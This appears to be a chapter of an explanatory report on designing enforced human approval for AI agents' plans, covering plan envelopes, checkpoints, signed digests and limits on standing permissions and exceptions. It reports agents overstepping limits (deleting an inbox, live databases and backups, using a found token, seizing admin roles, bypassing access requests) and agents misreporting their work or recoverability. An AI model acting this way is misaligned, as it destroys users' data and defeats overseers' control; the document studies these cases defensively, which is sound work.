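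The two studies' results may differ because participants in the first had to work out the assumptions themselves, while the display in the second supplied them. The tasks also differed, so this is only a guess. Neither study involved a plan that an agent would later carry out with real money or data. In the writing study, the system had produced the draft along with the plan, so participants were not deciding whether work should begin. Plan approval requires fewer decisions than per-action approval, but these experiments do not establish that it catches dangerous plans more often.

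### How the work departs from the plan

Even when a user judges a plan perfectly, the agent can still make mistakes turning it into commands. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the agent had a plan with the top quality rating in 717 tasks, but produced a wrong result in 235 of them, about a third. In 48.9% of these failures, the agent chose the right kinds of action but got at least one parameter wrong, such as which itinerary to book. In another 48.5%, it failed to produce a valid action at some step. An invalid action will often stop the work, but an action with a wrong parameter, such as a payment to the wrong account, can go through normally.

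Vague steps leave choices to the agent. The address plan includes a check that no customer is missing from the new table. The agent could compare every customer number, or it could only count the rows. Both tables could have 10,000 rows even if one customer is missing from the new table and another appears twice.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives similar examples from longer tasks. An agent that drops incomplete records from an analysis changes the population that the results describe. An agent tidying up after a session may delete saved data that the user wanted to keep. To test whether AI monitors could detect unwanted changes, the researchers prepared 500 software changes that altered documented behaviour but still passed the existing tests. Running those tests as the last step of a plan would not have revealed any of the changes.

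The agent's account of its progress may also be wrong. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports a preliminary study in which the most common error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it took. Some participants also missed where a mistake began because the agent kept working and they expected it to correct itself. A list of completed steps that matches the approved plan is therefore weak evidence that the agent followed that plan.

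Circumstances can also change between approval and execution. Suppose the administrator approves the address plan on Tuesday, after finding that three programs read the old table. On Wednesday a colleague connects a fourth program to that table, for returned parcels. The administrator's review was correct, but the plan is no longer safe to run on Thursday.

When an agent meets an obstacle, it often makes a new plan. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another case, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Machine review blocked both actions. Both would have served the stated goal and could have fallen under a plan with the steps "share the report" and "set up billing access". Anthropic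 selected these cases to promote its product, so they do not show how common the problem is.

### Approving limits along with the plan

Per-action approval would let a reviewer see many of these departures, but it would bring back the 2,000 decisions a month. The company can instead have the administrator approve an envelope along with the plan. An envelope is a set of limits within which the agent can choose its own commands and correct small mistakes. It specifies the permitted targets, the budget, the methods and an end date. It also lists triggers, events after which the agent must stop and get new approval. Software outside the agent has to enforce these limits and triggers, because otherwise the envelope is only another instruction to the agent.

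A list of targets limits "share the report" to sharing it on the internal drive. A list of methods prevents the agent from replacing a failed step with something the reviewer never considered. The budget limits how much damage a repeated mistake can do, and the end date limits how outdated the reviewer's information can become. To reduce vagueness further, He and colleagues suggest showing the agent's expected action beside each step of the plan. This works only for actions that do not depend on earlier results.

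The envelope does not prevent harm from an action that the reviewer has permitted. In the first version of the address plan, deleting the old table would have been within the limits and would still have made billing fail. The reviewer should check both whether the intended steps make sense and how much harm the agent could do within the envelope.

Narrow limits can bring back the interruptions that plan approval was supposed to remove. If triggers stop one plan in five, the company has 100 more decisions to make each month. If they stop every plan three times, it is back to 2,000 decisions a month. Very wide limits avoid these interruptions, but then approving a plan decides little about how it will be carried out.

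### One approval for a laboratory campaign

The laboratory agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* worked under such an envelope on a real instrument. Chemists in Toronto wanted to know which of six oxidant systems, at which of four doses, would produce the most azobenzene, an orange dye-type compound. They prepared 28 small samples, including four controls. The agent chose which sample to measure next, interpreted the result and decided whether to repeat the measurement.

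Besides the limits described earlier, the researcher's approval fixed the measure of success and the injection volume. The budget was 20 injections, each measuring one sample. A separate switch had to be on before the agent could run anything. When the agent tried to submit an injection too early, the software blocked it. Once the campaign was under way, the agent could work alone for long periods. The longest lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the researcher sent no message and the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

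The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign room, and the software refused or deferred 12 requests. Most of these involved repeated requests or conflicts over the instrument. None involved a forbidden sample, an unapproved method or an exhausted budget, so the campaign did not show whether those limits would hold. The researchers also did not use the emergency stop or test a trigger that pauses the work for human review. The software checks do not assess whether an experiment is chemically hazardous, so that judgement has to come before approval.

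About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the budget to 30 injections. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number went directly into the campaign record, outside the approval step. The researcher wanted this change, but anyone else able to write to that record could presumably have raised the limit the same way. In the currency experiment, too, participants who discovered a fault during execution could not return to the plan. Without a quick, official way to amend an envelope, people will work around it.

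The campaign used exactly 20 injections. Another 12 did not count towards the budget, including 11 that the agent had submitted individually before the approval. A company that sets a budget should therefore check which work the budget covers.

The size of the budget may also affect how an agent works. When the researchers later replayed the stored measurements with different budgets, the agent typically measured the best sample at about its seventh injection under tighter limits. When the budget covered all 28 samples, it worked through them in order and reached the best one at the 21st. They ran the largest budget only once, so this may have been chance, but a reviewer can't assume that a generous limit is harmless just because the agent doesn't have to use all of it.

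### An envelope for the address plan

The administrator could approve limits for the revised address plan, which also moves the billing program. She expects the agent to copy about 2,800 addresses.

| Part of the envelope | Approved limit |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Move all customer addresses to the new table while orders, deliveries and billing continue |
| Permitted targets | Read and rename the old table; read the new table and add rows; change the table setting in the ordering, delivery and billing programs |
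| Methods | The copy script that the administrator has read and the company's usual release tool; no other scripts or passwords |
| Budget | At most 3,000 new rows, no changes to existing rows, and two attempts to switch each program |
| End date | Friday at 6 p.m., three days after approval |
| Not permitted | Permanently deleting any table |

The agent would need fresh approval if any of these things happened:

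- A comparison of customer numbers and addresses finds anything missing or different in the new table.
- The copy would add more than 3,000 rows.
- The database log shows that any program besides the three on the list has read the old table in the past 35 days.
- The agent needs another target or method, or wants to change the order of the steps.
- The end date passes before the work is finished.

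The log check would have caught the fault in the first version of the plan, because a monthly billing program would appear in a 35-day log. It would also find the new program for returned parcels if that program had already read the table. The administrator should prefer triggers like this, which software can measure. A rule that the agent must ask "if anything important changes" depends on the agent recognising the change and choosing to report it.

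Stopping can also cause harm. If the agent has moved the ordering program but not the delivery program when a trigger fires, new addresses may go into the new table while drivers still get addresses from the old one. The envelope should let the agent switch programs back to the old table without asking, as long as it first preserves any new addresses. The request for fresh approval should show which steps have already run and how the proposed limits differ from the old ones. If the administrator agrees, she approves a new version, and the software stops accepting actions under the old one.

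The agent only renames the old table. After 60 days and at least one completed billing run, the administrator can decide whether to delete it.

If 100 of the company's 500 monthly plans need a later decision on deletion and triggers stop another 100, the administrator has 700 decisions a month instead of 2,000. At five minutes for each deletion and ten for each trigger, the extra decisions raise her monthly workload from 125 hours to 150. She would be busy about 90% of the time instead of 75%, and the average wait would more than double in the simple queueing model used earlier. The company would need another reviewer for part of the week, or would have to require approval for fewer plans.

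## Making sure work cannot proceed without approval

In two widely reported incidents, users relied on written instructions rather than enforced limits, and their agents deleted data that the instructions were meant to protect.

### An inbox and a company database

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting messages in bulk. In posts reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. Her screenshots show that she asked what it was doing at 6:00 p.m. and had told it to stop three times by 6:03, while it kept issuing commands.

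Yue said the same request had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long conversation to make room for more, and she believes this removed her instruction. But according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, when Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without approval, it replied that it did and had broken the rule. Her question repeated the instruction, however, so the agent could have given this answer even if compaction had removed the original.

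It is also unclear why her messages did not stop it. Tom's Hardware reports that other users told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop". Her messages all contained other words, such as "STOP OPENCLAW". Whatever the cause, the agent could delete email the whole time, and the only safeguard was text in a conversation. Afterwards it saved another written instruction, a "hard rule" in its memory file to get approval first.

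The earlier incident was in July 2025 on Replit, a platform where people create software by describing it to an agent. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had spent nine days building an app. He declared a freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. The agent then deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. According to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters, but Replit gave users no way to enforce a freeze. The app used one database for testing and live data, which Lemkin's team had not realised, and the agent could change it directly.

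Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote that it "should never be possible". The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Fortune reported that he recovered it himself, while a press article quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide already described a way to undo database changes. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries returned nothing, but a language model produced this explanation after the event, so it is poor evidence of what went wrong.

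Replit responded by changing what the agent can access. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can modify only a development database, and for most apps it can view live data through a read-only copy. Changes to the live database's structure take effect when the user approves them and then publishes the app. The company also announced a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

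### An enforced checkpoint, step by step

At the example company, an enforced checkpoint for the address plan would work like this:

1. The agent prepares the plan with a login that can read the database but cannot change it.
2. It submits the plan as a structured request.
3. A separate service stores the request, and the work waits there.
4. The database administrator approves it by a means that the agent cannot produce.
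5. Another program, the executor, holds the password for making changes. It checks the approval and runs the approved steps.
6. If no approval arrives by the deadline, the service refuses the request.

The first step matters most, because an agent with the password can act whether or not anyone approves. Vivek Vuppala, a product manager, gives an example in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team was testing an assistant that was meant to file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly.

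Vuppala recommends a design in which the agent's connection can only check who has access, while a separate service has permission to change it. The application then refuses any attempt by the agent to change access, whether a deadline, a misleading document or the agent's own reasoning led to it. His article is an opinion piece and gives no figures on how often agents attempt this, but the design does not depend on the frequency.

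An agent that has lost its official password can still act without approval if it finds another. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent ran into a login problem in a test environment, found an access token in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the live database and its backups in a single call. The company in the example should therefore search everything its agents can read for passwords and tokens, including the old maintenance script. It should cancel any it finds and issue replacements with narrower permissions to the programs that need them.

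A structured request has separate fields for the server, tables, scripts, number of rows and end time. A request to "tidy up customer addresses" would leave the executor to interpret it. Vuppala advises using the system's internal identifiers, because display names can change and two items may have the same name. For instance, a test database and a live database may both contain a table called "addresses".

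Where an agent uses many outside tools, the company can place a proxy between the agent and the tools. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built one that forwards each call, blocks it or holds it for a person. The proxy also holds the call for a person if no rule fits or the software fails to classify the tool. The weak point is the classification, which a language model does from each tool's description. On 100 tools it had not seen before, its labels for what the tool does fully matched those of human annotators in 69% of cases, and the main label matched in 90%. The sample deliberately included difficult tools, so the model may do better on ordinary ones, but a dangerous tool mislabeled as harmless could still run without approval. For a database with a dozen kinds of action, people can write the labels themselves.

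The approval request must be stored outside the agent's process, so that a crash, restart or compaction cannot remove it, and the agent must not be able to edit it. In the laboratory campaign described earlier, the larger budget was written directly into the campaign record after approval. A company should treat any way of making such a change as a defect.

Once the administrator has approved the plan, the executor takes the table names and limits from the stored request and ignores any later output from the agent. It also checks that she still has the authority to approve such plans. If it cannot reach the approval record, it does nothing.

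A program that waits for approval needs explicit code to refuse the action if the wait times out. The full sample program in Cloudflare's developer guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns* waits up to seven days for approval of an expense claim, then processes the claim without checking whether anyone approved it. A shorter example on the same page, which deals with timeouts, stops with an error if there is no approval. If a timeout returns an empty result, as the shorter example assumes, the full program would process the claim even though nobody had answered. Developers copy sample code, so this defect is worth looking for.

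Refusing requests by default will sometimes delay good work. Cloudflare's guide shows how to send a reminder after four hours and refer the request to a manager after 24. Urgent cases may need an emergency procedure, but an unanswered request should never be treated as approved.

### Evidence that a person approved

If an agent can operate the administrator's computer, it may be able to click the Approve button in her open session. The log would then contain an approval under her name that she never gave. Cloudflare's sample code has a related gap. Its approval function accepts the approver's name as ordinary text, and the example doesn't check who sent it, so a developer has to add that check.

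For high-risk requests, Vuppala recommends a passkey or a biometric check. A passkey is a secret cryptographic key stored on a phone or small hardware device. The device uses the key to produce a signature after the owner touches or unlocks it. The agent should have no control over that device. A company can check this by having a test agent try to approve its own harmless request.

Stéphane Gervais, who runs a technology company, warns that firms use the phrase "human-approved" for several different kinds of evidence. Gervais, in *What proof of human presence must mean*, separates them roughly as follows:

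| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A touch on a security device | Someone was there | Who it was |
| A correct PIN or matching fingerprint | The registered user took part | Whether someone replayed a recording or used a stolen PIN |
| A liveness check | The face or fingerprint came from a living person at that moment | Whether this was the right person, and what they agreed to |
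| Deliberate confirmation of the displayed details | Someone accepted these terms | Whether they understood them |

A camera may capture a user's face during ordinary work, so a face scan can succeed when the user doesn't intend to approve anything. In such cases, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires an explicit act, such as tapping a button. Gervais adds that a person who intends to log in has not yet approved a particular action.

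For the address plan, the administrator should therefore see the details, which must come from the stored request that the executor will use, and confirm them with her passkey. If the agent writes the text on the screen, she could approve "rename the old table" when the stored request would delete it. A screen can be wrong even if no agent interferes. In Cloudflare's sample code, the list of pending expenses contains a placeholder amount of zero, which the developer has to replace with the real one.

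People also lose devices and injure their fingers, so an approval system needs a second way to approve. NIST requires a non-biometric option wherever biometric login is in use. Gervais argues that the backup method needs controls suited to the action being approved. If an ordinary email link can replace the administrator's passkey, anyone with access to her email can pass the checkpoint.

### Tying the approval to one request

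An approval from the right person can still authorise the wrong action. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, imagines an employee who approves an agent's purchase of machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different delivery address. The approval should then lapse, because the employee agreed to a different purchase.

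Software can detect such changes with a digest, a short fingerprint that it calculates from a text. The same text always produces the same digest, and changing even one digit in the text produces a different digest. With a sound method, nobody can in practice construct a second text with the same digest. SHA-256, a common method, always produces a 64-character digest, however long the text is.

When the agent submits the address plan, the service puts all the fields, including a unique request number and the end date, in a fixed order and calculates the digest. The administrator signs that digest with a passkey. Before acting, the executor recalculates the digest from the request it received and compares it with the signed one. The shortened digests below are invented.

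| What reaches the executor | Digest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The approved plan, with at most 3,000 new rows | 7c1e90b4 | Runs |
| The same plan with at most 30,000 new rows | e25a17df | Refused: different digest |
| The same plan, but deleting the old table | 41b8c60a | Refused: different digest |
| The approved plan again, after it has finished | 7c1e90b4 | Refused: approval already used |
| The approved plan, first submitted after Friday at 6 p.m. | 7c1e90b4 | Refused: approval expired |

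The digest matches in the last two rows, so the executor also needs a clock and a record of which approvals it has used. For a plan with several steps, it counts the attempts at each step. For example, it permits two attempts to switch each program.

Single-use approvals can cause trouble when a reply gets lost. Suppose the executor copies the addresses, but the network fails before the agent receives the reply, so the agent sends the step again. Vuppala's design handles a similar case by returning the original tracking number when the same caller repeats an identical request. The executor can likewise return the earlier result instead of copying the addresses again. Without this safeguard, a payment system could pay the same invoice twice.

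The digest covers only the request, so it stays the same if a colleague connects a fourth program to the old table after the approval, even though the plan is no longer safe. To catch this, the service can also store a digest of the list of programs that read the table. Before switching a program or renaming the table, the executor fetches the current list and recalculates its digest. If the list now includes a fourth program, the new digest will not match the stored one, so the approval lapses and the administrator gets a new request.

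Someone has to choose which facts belong in this second digest. If it covered every row of the old table, the approval would lapse whenever a customer's address changed, but if it covered only the table's name, it would not reflect the new program. A program could also connect between the check and the action, so where the database allows it, the executor should lock the table before checking and release it only after acting.

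A time limit on approvals helps with changes that nobody thought to check for. If something relevant changes at random about once every 30 working days, the chance that it changes during an approval is roughly one in ten if the approval lasts three days and about one in 3,000 if it lasts five minutes. Tsipursky gives five minutes as an example limit for a narrowly defined action. The address plan takes longer than that, so it depends more on the checks of the database's state.

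### The European payment rule

Banks in the European Union already have to tie approvals to transactions in this way. Gervais cites Article 5 of the regulation on strong customer authentication, which supplements the EU's second payment services directive. For the remote electronic payments it covers, the payer must see the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and changing either one invalidates the code. If a customer approves a €400 payment to a garage, the code will not work for €4,000 or for another recipient.

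The rule suits payments well because the amount and the payee largely determine what the customer can lose. The risk in a database plan doesn't come down to so few details, so the company has to decide which ones matter. The simplest solution is to include every field in the digest. Even a spelling correction then requires fresh approval, but there is rarely a good reason to edit a plan after someone has approved it.

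Payments also show why the approval screen must be independent of the agent. Secure Payment Confirmation, a draft standard from the web standards body W3C, addresses the case of a merchant who shows the customer one amount and sends the bank another. The browser displays the payment details, and the bank or other party that verifies the payment compares the signed details with the transaction it expects. An agent that writes its own approval screen could likewise show the reviewer one action and submit another.

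The payment rule does not protect customers from approving a payment they shouldn't make. If a fraudster persuades a customer to pay €400 for a repair that will never happen, the customer sees the correct amount and payee, and the code is valid.

### Workflow pauses and protected branches

Companies can build much of this from existing tools. In a durable workflow pause, a program saves its position and the request, then stops running until a decision arrives. Cloudflare says such a wait can last for months. A developer can put the pause before any step, including a payment or an email.

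A protected deployment branch can enforce approval for program code. Developers keep separate lines of work on a program in branches, and a company can choose to release software from only one of them. The service that stores the code blocks changes to that branch until an authorised person approves them. An agent can write freely on other branches, but none of that work reaches customers without approval. Git, the version-tracking system most developers use, already identifies each version by a digest of its contents and history, which makes it easy to tie an approval to one exact version.

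| | Durable workflow pause | Protected deployment branch |
|---|---|---|
| What waits | One task, before a chosen step | A change to the code |
| What the approval covers | The request saved with the task | One version of the code |
| If nobody answers | The task ends, if the developer has handled the timeout | The code stays unreleased |
| Defects to check for | Other routes to the same tool; missing timeout check | Approvals that survive later changes; users exempt from the rule |
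| What it does not control | Anything the agent does outside the workflow | Direct changes to live data |

A protected branch has the advantage of blocking unapproved changes by default, with no extra code. However, it would not have saved Lemkin's data, because the agent sent commands directly to the live database without releasing any code. A pause in the workflow would not have helped either while the agent kept that access. Both arrangements need the separation of passwords described above.

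The address plan needs both a protected branch and an approval workflow. Switching the ordering, delivery and billing programs to the new table changes their settings, which the company can keep on the protected branch. Copying the addresses changes live data, so that step should wait for approval in the workflow.

Replit's publishing process applies a similar idea to changes in a database's structure. It warns the user about changes that could remove data and lets them try the app on a temporary copy of the live system before approving. The user still has to review the changes carefully. If a developer has renamed a table, the process drops the data unless the user confirms during publishing that the change is a rename.

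### What a valid approval proves

When every part works, the company can prove that someone using the administrator's passkey approved this exact request within the time limit, and that the executor ran that request. Gervais adds that records should distinguish a fresh approval from an action that ran under a standing rule. Otherwise an auditor may think a person approved that particular action when nobody did.

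Gervais also writes that even a well-designed process cannot prove that the person understood the request, acted freely or decided wisely. The administrator's signature would have been as valid on the first version of the address plan as on the second.

In Yan's experiment, 113 participants without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group set rules in advance that allowed a kind of action, forbade it or required the agent to ask. In that group, 148 of the excessive actions went ahead. Participants had personally approved 133 of them, and the other 15 ran automatically under a rule that allowed them. Stricter enforcement would not have stopped the 133, because each already had the approval it needed. The proportion could be different in a company, since some participants may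 have considered the extra actions useful and none had their own money or files at risk.

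## Limiting standing permissions, exceptions and emergency overrides

An enforced checkpoint stops an agent from acting without approval, but the agent's users can often turn the checkpoint off. They may write a rule that allows a whole class of commands, click "don't ask again", or start a session with all checks disabled. The agent can then delete data, for example, without anyone having decided on that particular deletion.

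Authorised skipping happens when work that needed an approval goes ahead because somebody with access to the settings has waived it. A standing rule that allows actions in advance leads to skipping only if it covers actions that the company meant a person to decide, such as permanently deleting a table. Letting agents count customers freely, as the company in the example does, is not skipping, because counting changes nothing.

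### How often users turn approvals off

In June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code users who run the agent from the command line had written a rule that lets it run certain commands without asking, according to a post in which Anthropic promotes its machine review. The post also reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any program in a general-purpose language such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly the same as allowing every command.

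A standing rule that allows Python commands checks only that the command starts Python. The agent can therefore write a new Python program that deletes a table and run it without approval. A user who only wanted to avoid an approval request every time the agent ran a test has also allowed the deletion.

Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. Nearly half of users had in effect allowed everything if the figures cover all users, and about a quarter had if they cover only those with a rule. At some point, 62% of users had also disabled the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

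These settings probably account for far more skipped checkpoints than agents that get around checkpoints on their own. Even if agents did so in 1% of the sessions that started with the checks on, there would still be 33 sessions with the checks off for every session in which an agent got around them.

However, Anthropic counted users and sessions rather than actions, so its figures don't show how many dangerous commands ran without approval. Some of these sessions presumably ran on isolated machines that held nothing valuable.

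### What practitioners and experienced users do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 about how they decide on an agent's requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (respondents could choose several answers). A third had become less careful over time.

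Most respondents still wanted limits. 56.1% would never give an agent administrator rights, and 23.4% would never let it delete anything. Some interviewees gave blanket approval but kept certain commands, passwords or sensitive code off limits. A Python rule can remove such limits even when the person who has it wants them.

The study relied on self-reports from volunteers recruited through contacts and social media, so people with strong views on permissions may be overrepresented. The percentages are a poor estimate of how common each habit is, but they show that some professionals use default and blanket approval.

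Experienced users rely on automatic approval more often, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its agents. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%.

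Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to stepping in when something looks wrong. There are other possible explanations. Someone who has turned approvals off can no longer refuse a request, so interrupting is the main way left to object. People who go on to use an agent hundreds of times may also have been different from the start.

Even if Anthropic is right, interrupting comes too late to stop a fast deletion, so a company should not exempt experienced staff from approvals for irreversible actions.

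### An experiment with rules written by users

Users could instead write rules that allow some actions and forbid others. Yan's experiment, described earlier, compared this approach with two others over a simulated day of 18 actions. The seven actions that went beyond the user's request, which Yan calls overreach, included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading the user's bank transactions.

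One group decided on every action. A second group had machine review, in which a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

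| | Approve everything | Machine review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach requests that participants approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the group that wrote its own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between own rules and machine review was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules also did not reliably save time over approving everything.

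Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most rules left the decision until a request came up. Of the group's 245 cases of overreach, the "never" rules blocked 31 and the "ask" rules produced 199 requests. Participants approved 133 of those requests, as mentioned earlier.

If they had approved these requests at the 40% rate of the group that decided on everything, about 95 cases of overreach would have gone ahead instead of 148. The design would then have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than requiring a decision on everything did. The higher approval rate therefore explains the whole gap.

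Yan could not establish why people approved more under their own rules. Part of the reason may be that those most opposed to an action chose "never", so they had no request to refuse. But even if all 31 automatically blocked cases had been requests and participants had refused every one, the approval rate would still have been 58%. Writing rules may also have made participants feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test this.

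Participants' earlier intentions were a weak guide to their later decisions. They approved 24 of the 56 overreaching requests for actions they had said at the start the agent should never take. The agent's task never required private information, so a "never" rule for that category would not have interfered with it. If everyone had chosen that rule, 36 of the 148 cases would not have gone ahead, but only ten of the 35 participants did. The caution of the rest was understandable, because "never" rules in other categories also blocked 11 actions that the task required.

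The experiment has serious limits besides the lack of real consequences. It covered a single day, used four broad categories, and had only one author, Yan. Yan first assigned participants at random, but then recruited more people only for the group with its own rules. Among the 94 eligible participants from the random stage, the gap from approving everything was larger, at 25.0 points, but only 16 had written rules.

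Overreach is also not always harmful. All 31 people whose rules made the agent ask them first let it call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Still, for each of the seven actions, including permanently deleting an old timesheet, approval was highest among people with their own rules. An "ask" rule protects people only if whoever receives the request is prepared to refuse it. The company should forbid any kind of action the agent doesn't need.

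### The disruption at Amazon Web Services

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had failed the previous December after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to The Standard's summary, the outage lasted 13 hours, and Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon disputed the report in a public statement, and The Decoder covered parts of both accounts.

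| | Press account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | 13 hours without a system that customers use | A brief interruption to a cost-reporting service in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment | User error: an engineer had broader permissions than expected |
| Approval | AI tools had the operator's permissions, with no peer review | By default, Kiro asks before taking any action |
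| Other incidents | At least one more outage involving AI tools | No second event affected AWS |

Amazon maintains that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same disruption. That may be true, but a checkpoint has to stop the deletion whoever is to blame. By both accounts, the permissions were very broad and Kiro's default of requesting approval first did not prevent the disruption. Amazon did not say in its statement whether the engineer approved the change or had turned the requests off. Either way, a request that only the operator has to answer is a weak safeguard against the operator's own mistakes.

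Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory, so a second person now has to approve access to its live systems. The company described this as one of several safeguards and gave no figures on its effect.

A later dispute about Amazon's shopping site is weaker evidence. In March 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) described a return to more human involvement after a series of outages. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents. It also cited CNBC's report that the reference disappeared before a meeting about them.

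In a second statement, Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates the statement to 11 March. Amazon also said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that in this case an engineer followed bad advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. A checkpoint on the agent's own actions would not have caught that error, because the engineer was the one who acted on the advice.

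### Granting an exception

A company cannot refuse every exception, because some approvals turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose that 120 of the example company's 500 monthly plans correct postcodes, and the head of customer service asks to run them without approval. The company could grant a much narrower exception than the one requested:

| | Requested | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Any change to customer addresses | Correcting postcodes in the new address table |
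| Size | No limit | At most 50 rows per plan |
| Method | Any Python program | One script that the agent cannot edit |
| End date | None | 30 days after approval |
| Owner | Head of customer service | Head of finance, whose department sends the bills |

An exception's scope matters most. If none of the month's ten harmful plans are among the postcode corrections, a reviewer who catches 60% of the harmful plans they see will still stop six of the ten on average. The broader exception would also have covered the first version of the address plan, which would have destroyed the billing data. If it covered four of the ten harmful plans, the reviewer would see only the other six, and the checkpoint would stop 36% of the total on average.

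The agent must not be able to edit the script, or it could put a different program under the approved name. The software can check the script's digest before each run. Limits on where the agent can make changes also matter. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too.

A refusal also needs a defined scope. Another interviewee refused several of an agent's requests while fixing a fault. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach complied with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users reject either a single action or an entire approach. If the administrator refuses to let an agent delete the old table, for example, she should be able to rule out every method of deleting it.

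An end date stops exceptions from piling up. If staff create ten a month and none expire, the company has 120 after a year. If each expires after 30 days, the company has about ten at any time. When an exception expires, the work should go back through the checkpoint, and the owner should see how often agents used the exception before deciding whether to renew it. Renewals can become as automatic as any other approval, so unused exceptions should lapse.

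The owner should be someone other than the requester, because the requester benefits from faster work and may not be affected by any damage. The database administrator is a poor choice too, since every exception shortens her queue. In the example, the head of finance has a reason to ask what could go wrong with the bills. The administrator should still check the technical limits, which the head of finance may not understand.

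Some software offers to turn repeated approvals into a permanent rule. Yan suggests, for example, that after several approved messages to the same recipient, the software could propose a rule for that recipient for the user to confirm. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than a settled preference. A company can use such proposals to identify possible exceptions, but the owner should decide whether to grant them.

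### Central settings and a count of exceptions

Limits on exceptions are useless if employees can override them on their own computers. The company should store its rules where neither employees nor agents can edit them. Employees should be able to add restrictions but not remove any. In Yan's software, the most restrictive rule applies when several fit the same action, so a user's "allow" rule cannot cancel the company's "ask" rule.

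Claude Code has some of the necessary controls. Administrators can set a default mode for the whole organisation, and Anthropic reports that Garner Health did this for all 550 employees. But users can normally change modes with a keyboard shortcut. Administrators should therefore log in as an ordinary employee and try to leave the required mode, including by starting a session with the checks off.

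In automatic mode, where machine review replaces most approval requests, Claude Code ignores rules broad enough to permit any command. But the rules stay in the user's settings file and take effect again when the user switches to another mode. Administrators should remove such rules rather than rely on users to stay in automatic mode.

Strict central settings can drive people to other tools if the number of approval requests stays the same. According to Anthropic, engineers at the payroll company Gusto were using the bypass option to avoid constant requests, so Gusto adopted automatic mode. Machine review can take over routine decisions, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

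The company also needs to count how much work skips the checkpoint. A count of rules is not enough, because one broad rule can let through thousands of actions. For each action that normally needs approval, the log should record whether it ran with a fresh approval, under an exception, with the checks off, or through an emergency override. One month's count for the 500 plans might look like this:

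| How the plan ran | Plans |
|---|---|
| Fresh approval | 410 |
| Approved exception | 75 |
| Checks off | 12 |
| Emergency override | 3 |

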